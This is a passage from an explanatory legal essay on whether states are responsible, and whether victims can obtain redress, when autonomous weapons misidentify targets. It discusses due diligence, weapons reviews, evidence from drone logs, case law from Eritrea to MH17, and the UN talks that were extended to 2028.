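Seixas-Nunes bases the duty to train on several articles of Additional Protocol I, including Article 83, which requires states to include humanitarian law in military instruction. Bo and colleagues note that the protocol does not expressly require training on particular weapons, but say the duties to ensure respect and to take feasible precautions arguably imply it. They also suggest that the legal advisers required by Article 82 may have to be available while engineers are designing and programming the weapon.

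Lawyers disagree about how much a commander must know about an autonomous weapon. The American scholar James Kraska argues that commanders must understand what the weapon can do in a given environment but not the details of how it works. Seixas-Nunes goes further, inferring from a ruling on an Eritrean air raid that a commander would have to know about "every single technological update". Engineers who retrained a drone between missions could brief the commander on the new version's weaknesses, but no briefing could stay current if the drone learned in flight. In that case, the most useful thing to teach the commander would be when not to use the drone.

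Programmers would have to learn the law and the realities of the battlefield, because they would encode the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. Seixas-Nunes warns about poor design by citing Horizon, the faulty accounting software that the British Post Office relied on to prosecute its sub-postmasters.

### A breach before the strike

The Eritrean case is a good precedent for holding a state responsible for poor preparation. On 5 June 1998 Eritrean jets attacked the Ethiopian town of Mekele. Eritrea said it was aiming at the airport, but two of the four sorties dropped cluster bombs near a school and killed dozens of civilians. In its 2004 ruling, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission was not convinced that Eritrea had meant to hit the neighbourhood. It recognised that the pilots and the people who programmed the aircraft's computers were "utterly inexperienced",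 and that both computers might have contained the same wrong target data. It still held Eritrea liable for not taking all feasible precautions. Eritrea had not joined Additional Protocol I, so the commission applied the Protocol's Article 57 as customary law.

Seixas-Nunes mistakenly writes that the pilots were inexperienced "in the use of AWS"; they were flying ordinary crewed jets. But the case is more useful to him than he seems to realise, because the commission held a state responsible for a strike that may have resulted from bad computer data, without finding that anyone had intended to attack civilians.

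A state can also breach a duty of care before anyone is hurt. The ILC Articles do not require damage for a breach unless the obligation itself does. A party to the protocol that fields the drone without a review therefore violates Article 36 even if the drone never hits a civilian.

Compensation is harder to obtain, because the families must connect the omission to the deaths. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It awarded no compensation, because it could not be certain enough that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had acted. The court was less demanding in 2022, when it required Uganda to prove that its failures as an occupying power had not caused particular injuries in the Congolese district of Ituri. A state that skipped its weapons review could argue that the drone would have passed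 anyway. Eritrea could not make that argument, because its failure lay in the conduct of the raid.

This second route to responsibility fits awkwardly with Seixas-Nunes's categories. If a state was careless, one of its officials usually was too, which makes the violation an accident and not an error. Due diligence therefore does little to establish responsibility for errors, the cases he most wants to solve. But a state can be careless even when no individual is. A ministry might divide the testing among five offices, each of which does its job properly, while nobody checks how the software performs at dusk. His scheme has no obvious place for such a case.

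### The careful state

Suppose the drone hits the bus even though the state did everything right. The state reviewed the drone for use on this kind of road, tested it on loaded buses in dust and low sun, froze the software and briefed the commander, who limited the mission to one hour on a stretch with no recent civilian traffic.

If due diligence is the only standard, the state is not responsible. The United States took a similar position in 2021, when it told the group of experts that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or equipment malfunctions "is not a violation of IHL as such". Seixas-Nunes takes the opposite view in the thesis, arguing that states "shall accept their full responsibility" for errors. Switzerland seemed closer to his view in 2017, when it argued that states remain responsible for "unlawful acts and resulting harm" that their autonomous weapons cause, even through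 malfunction. But that wording does not settle whether hitting the bus was unlawful.

| Case | Seixas-Nunes's direct attribution | Due diligence alone |
|---|---|---|
| The state skips the review, but the drone hits no civilians | No violation by the weapon to attribute | Responsible, if it has joined Additional Protocol I |
| The state skips the tests, and the drone hits the bus | Responsible | Responsible, but the families may have to show that tests would have prevented the strike |
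| The state takes every reasonable measure, and the drone hits the bus | Responsible | Not responsible |
| The same state changes nothing, and the drone hits another bus for the same reason | Responsible | Probably responsible |

Seixas-Nunes does not clearly explain how his two arguments fit together. In the book, he maintains that the deploying state is always responsible for errors, so its diligence cannot affect whether it is responsible. Yet in "Scapegoats!" he notes that scholars see no individual accountability for software errors, and replies that the rules on precautions and weapons reviews impose duties of due diligence on states. Under that reply, a state that had taken due care would not be responsible. In his July 2022 post, he asks whether deploying states should bear "a higher level of responsibility", but does not say what that level would be.

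The two arguments are compatible if a state has both a duty to respect the ban on attacking civilians and a duty to take care that its forces and weapons comply with it. If the ban is objective, the careful state has broken it, and good preparation is no defence. If an honest mistake excuses the attack, only the duty of care remains, and the state has met it.

A court could try to avoid this result by relying on the *Alabama* case to require more care, perhaps even requiring a state to keep an unpredictable drone off the road. But Seixas-Nunes accepts that taking a risk in war is not in itself unlawful, and a court that treated every remaining risk as carelessness would in effect impose strict liability.

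Even a lenient standard of diligence becomes harder to meet after the first failure. Once the army knows that loaded buses confuse the drone, it has to find out why, retest the software and restrict its use in the meantime. A state that ignored the first failure could hardly call another of the same kind an honest mistake. But a neural network can fail in many different ways, and a standard based on diligence alone could excuse the first failure of each kind.

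## From legal responsibility to accountability in practice

Even if every lawyer agreed that the deploying state was responsible for what happened to the bus, the passengers' families might get nothing. Someone would have to find out what happened, bring a claim and get the state to pay. The ILC Articles do not set up an investigator or a court.

### The accountability trap

In the Brooklyn article, Seixas-Nunes calls this a "procedural accountability gap". He finds that states have a duty to review new weapons but in practice "tend to fall silent about their obligations in matters of weaponry". He fears this will lead to an "accountability trap", in which nobody takes autonomous weapons seriously and violations go unanswered.

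The limited public information about weapons reviews supports Seixas-Nunes. Most estimates published over the past decade put the number of states with a formal review procedure at around twenty or fewer, although 174 states have joined Additional Protocol I, which requires such reviews. The current number is uncertain because nobody keeps an official register.

Even fewer states publish anything about their reviews. The British defence ministry described its procedure in a 2016 booklet, and the Pentagon's rules on reviews are public, though Article 36 does not bind the United States. States hardly ever publish the findings, but the US Army printed a 1997 review of combat shotguns in its legal journal. Article 84 of the protocol requires parties to send each other the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it. That arguably covers review procedures, but not results. The group of experts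 on autonomous weapons has only encouraged states to share good practice voluntarily.

A state may review its weapons and publish nothing, because disclosing the conditions in which a drone fails would tell the enemy how to fool it. But outsiders cannot tell a secret review from no review at all, which is a serious problem for families whose claim depends on showing that the state was careless. Secrecy also slows the development of customary law, which is based on what states do and what they accept as binding. When states don't disclose their reviews, lawyers have little evidence that the duty to conduct them extends to states outside the protocol.

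The trap matters less for a claim about the strike itself. If the ban on attacking civilians is objective, the families do not need to know whether anyone reviewed the drone.

### What the drone's records could prove

At the International Court of Justice, whoever asserts a fact normally has to prove it. A government suing over the bus would have to show that the drone killed civilians and identify the state that launched it. Wreckage, radar tracks and phone footage might be enough to prove both. If the deploying state replied that the strike was an honest mistake, it would arguably have to prove that. The suing government would find it much harder to prove that the deploying state had tested the drone badly, because the deploying state would hold the test reports.

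The court has sometimes made allowances for this. In its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, on British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters, the court held that when one state exclusively controls the territory where the evidence lies, the other may rely more freely on inference. It then inferred that Albania must have known about the mines. A court could reason the same way about software that only the deploying state can inspect. But in the same case Britain refused to produce some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it.

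Investigators can also gather a lot of evidence without the accused state's help. In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. The evidence included missile fragments, intercepted calls and photographs of the launcher. The judges thought that whoever fired had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but they still found a violation, partly because Russia had taken no measures to ensure that targets were accurately identified. Seixas-Nunes discusses the flight in his book's section on digital evidence.

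Evidence of this kind can show who fired a missile but not why a neural network classified a bus as a troop carrier. In the Portuguese article, Seixas-Nunes asks what evidence a tribunal could get from a black box. He mentions the Pentagon research agency DARPA, which has funded work on AI that people can understand. He also quotes the philosopher Daniel Innerarity, who warns that continuous change makes a system incomprehensible.

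Seixas-Nunes himself proposes factual algorithms, which would report the factors the weapon had weighed. In the introduction to the book, he writes that only these would allow a court to establish "with certainty" who or what had caused a violation. Courts rarely require certainty, as the Malaysian case shows, but such reports would still be very useful.

Recording what went into the decision would be fairly easy. The drone could save its camera images, its position, the version of its software, the score it gave each vehicle and every command it received. If the weights were fixed, engineers could later run the same images through the same software and reproduce the result. They could also edit the luggage out of an image and run it again. If the score fell below the threshold for firing, the drone would not have fired without the luggage. AI researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.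 If the drone had been learning in flight, it would also have to save the weights it was using when it fired.

Showing which factors the network "weighed" is harder. Some programs highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the result most, but the highlighting can mislead. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods produced much the same picture even after the researchers scrambled the network's weights. A court could therefore see a clear outline of the bus without learning why the drone attacked it.

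The case of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how good records can help investigators work out what went wrong. Crew members on the *Vincennes* reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that it was climbing on a normal route for an airliner. The Navy's investigators concluded that the system had worked and that people under stress had misread the situation. The mistake was therefore not a software error in Seixas-Nunes's sense.

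The tapes could settle the matter because a crew acted on the computer's information before the missile was fired, so investigators could compare what the computer displayed with what the crew reported. An autonomous drone has no such crew. Its log could reveal a malfunction, such as a flap that didn't move when the software ordered it to. It could also reveal some faults of command, such as an officer extending the mission into an area with heavy civilian traffic. But the log would not show whether a programmer had seen the drone confuse buses with troop carriers during trials and said nothing.

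Investigators would therefore also need the software's history to tell an error from an accident. In *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, Kuwali, a Malawian brigadier general and law professor, recommends comprehensive logs of design, programming, testing, deployment and operational decisions, and would also hold states to account for failures in their weapons reviews. The logs would be more useful than factual algorithms for finding out who knew what. Even complete logs could not settle whether forty test runs at dusk were enough, because that depends on how much care the law requires.

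The state would still hold the records. The Navy investigated the *Vincennes* itself, and a government that dislikes what its investigators find can delay or withhold their report. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported in November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The system concerned is Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, which says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Nobody has shown that an autonomous weapon was involved, and Seixas-Nunes does not use the example. But the families in Minab face the same difficulty as the families of the bus passengers would, because the government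 they blame has the evidence.

### Where the families could go

The injured state has the first right to make a claim. In the case of the bus, that would normally be the passengers' own state. Zigane explains in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that other states may also invoke responsibility, because every state has a legal interest in the basic rules of humanitarian law. Under Article 48 of the ILC Articles, they can demand that the violation stop and that the victims receive reparation.

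Having a right to complain does not guarantee that a court can hear the complaint. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I do not give the court jurisdiction over disputes about them. About seventy states have accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general, often with exceptions. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

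Iran had to work around this after the *Vincennes* shot down its airliner. It sued in 1989 under two treaties on civil aviation, and the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court had ruled, so there was no judgment on whether the attack was lawful. The families of the Iranian victims were to receive $300,000 for each wage earner killed and $150,000 for each of the other victims. A claim over the bus could not rely on an aviation treaty.

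Relatives of some of the passengers had also filed suit in the United States against the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*. Under American law, the government keeps its immunity from suits over its forces' combatant activities in wartime, and the court held that the manufacturers were protected too. A similar suit over an autonomous drone would probably fail for the same reasons, whether careless programming or a software error caused the harm.

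Other national courts have reached different results. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, killing many civilians. Germany paid $5,000 to each of about a hundred families without accepting legal liability, and its highest civil court rejected claims for more. In 2022, however, a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for the 2007 bombing of a walled compound near Chora, also in Afghanistan. The Dutch state had not adequately explained why its forces considered the compound a military target. Under that approach, a state that could not explain its drone's choice of target would lose, which would help the families of the bus passengers a great deal.

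The families would probably have to sue in the deploying state's own courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing Italian victims of Nazi crimes to sue Germany in Italy. Germany kept its immunity despite the seriousness of the crimes, so a state would be unlikely to lose its immunity over a software error.

Individuals can take some states to a regional human rights court, but the United States and Israel are not subject to the European Court of Human Rights. Russia was still answerable to that court for Flight 17 after it ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, but the Kremlin said it would ignore the judgment. The International Criminal Court can order a convicted person to pay reparations, but in Seixas-Nunes's category of error there is nobody to convict.

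Claims commissions can handle thousands of cases without a separate trial for each, but governments usually set them up only after a war. In 2009 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission awarded about $174 million to Ethiopia and $161 million to Eritrea. Neither government is known to have paid. By contrast, a United Nations commission paid out about $52 billion for Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. It had the money because the Security Council had ordered Iraq, which had lost the war, to hand over part of its oil revenue. The Council could hardly impose such an order on a permanent member, which could veto it.

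Other states can still apply pressure without a court. Zigane suggests they could suspend exports of autonomous weapons and their components, or restrict access to the digital infrastructure the weapons need. She acknowledges that alliances and the profits of the arms trade make governments reluctant to do so. Such measures might get the drone grounded, but they would not compensate anyone directly.

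### More talks until 2028

A new treaty could include a duty to keep records, investigate or pay compensation, but states' joint statements so far are much more general. According to the 2019 guiding principles, as Seixas-Nunes quotes them, accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider human responsibility throughout a weapon's life cycle. The principles also call for risk assessments during design, testing and deployment. The group's 2022 statement on state responsibility did not settle the status of software errors.

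By August 2026 the group had a draft text with elements of a possible agreement. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, urged governments to strengthen the draft and use it as the basis for negotiating a legally binding instrument. It also wanted the negotiations to cover a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

At the November meeting in Geneva, countries reached a softened agreement to extend the talks for two more years (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026), but the meeting did not produce a mandate to negotiate. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributed the weak text to opposition from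 big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots therefore considers it more important to start negotiations than to hold them in any particular forum. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions set a precedent by negotiating treaties outside the convention in 1997 and 2008. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could require states to preserve a drone's logs and give them to an independent investigator. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia have not joined either of the earlier treaties.
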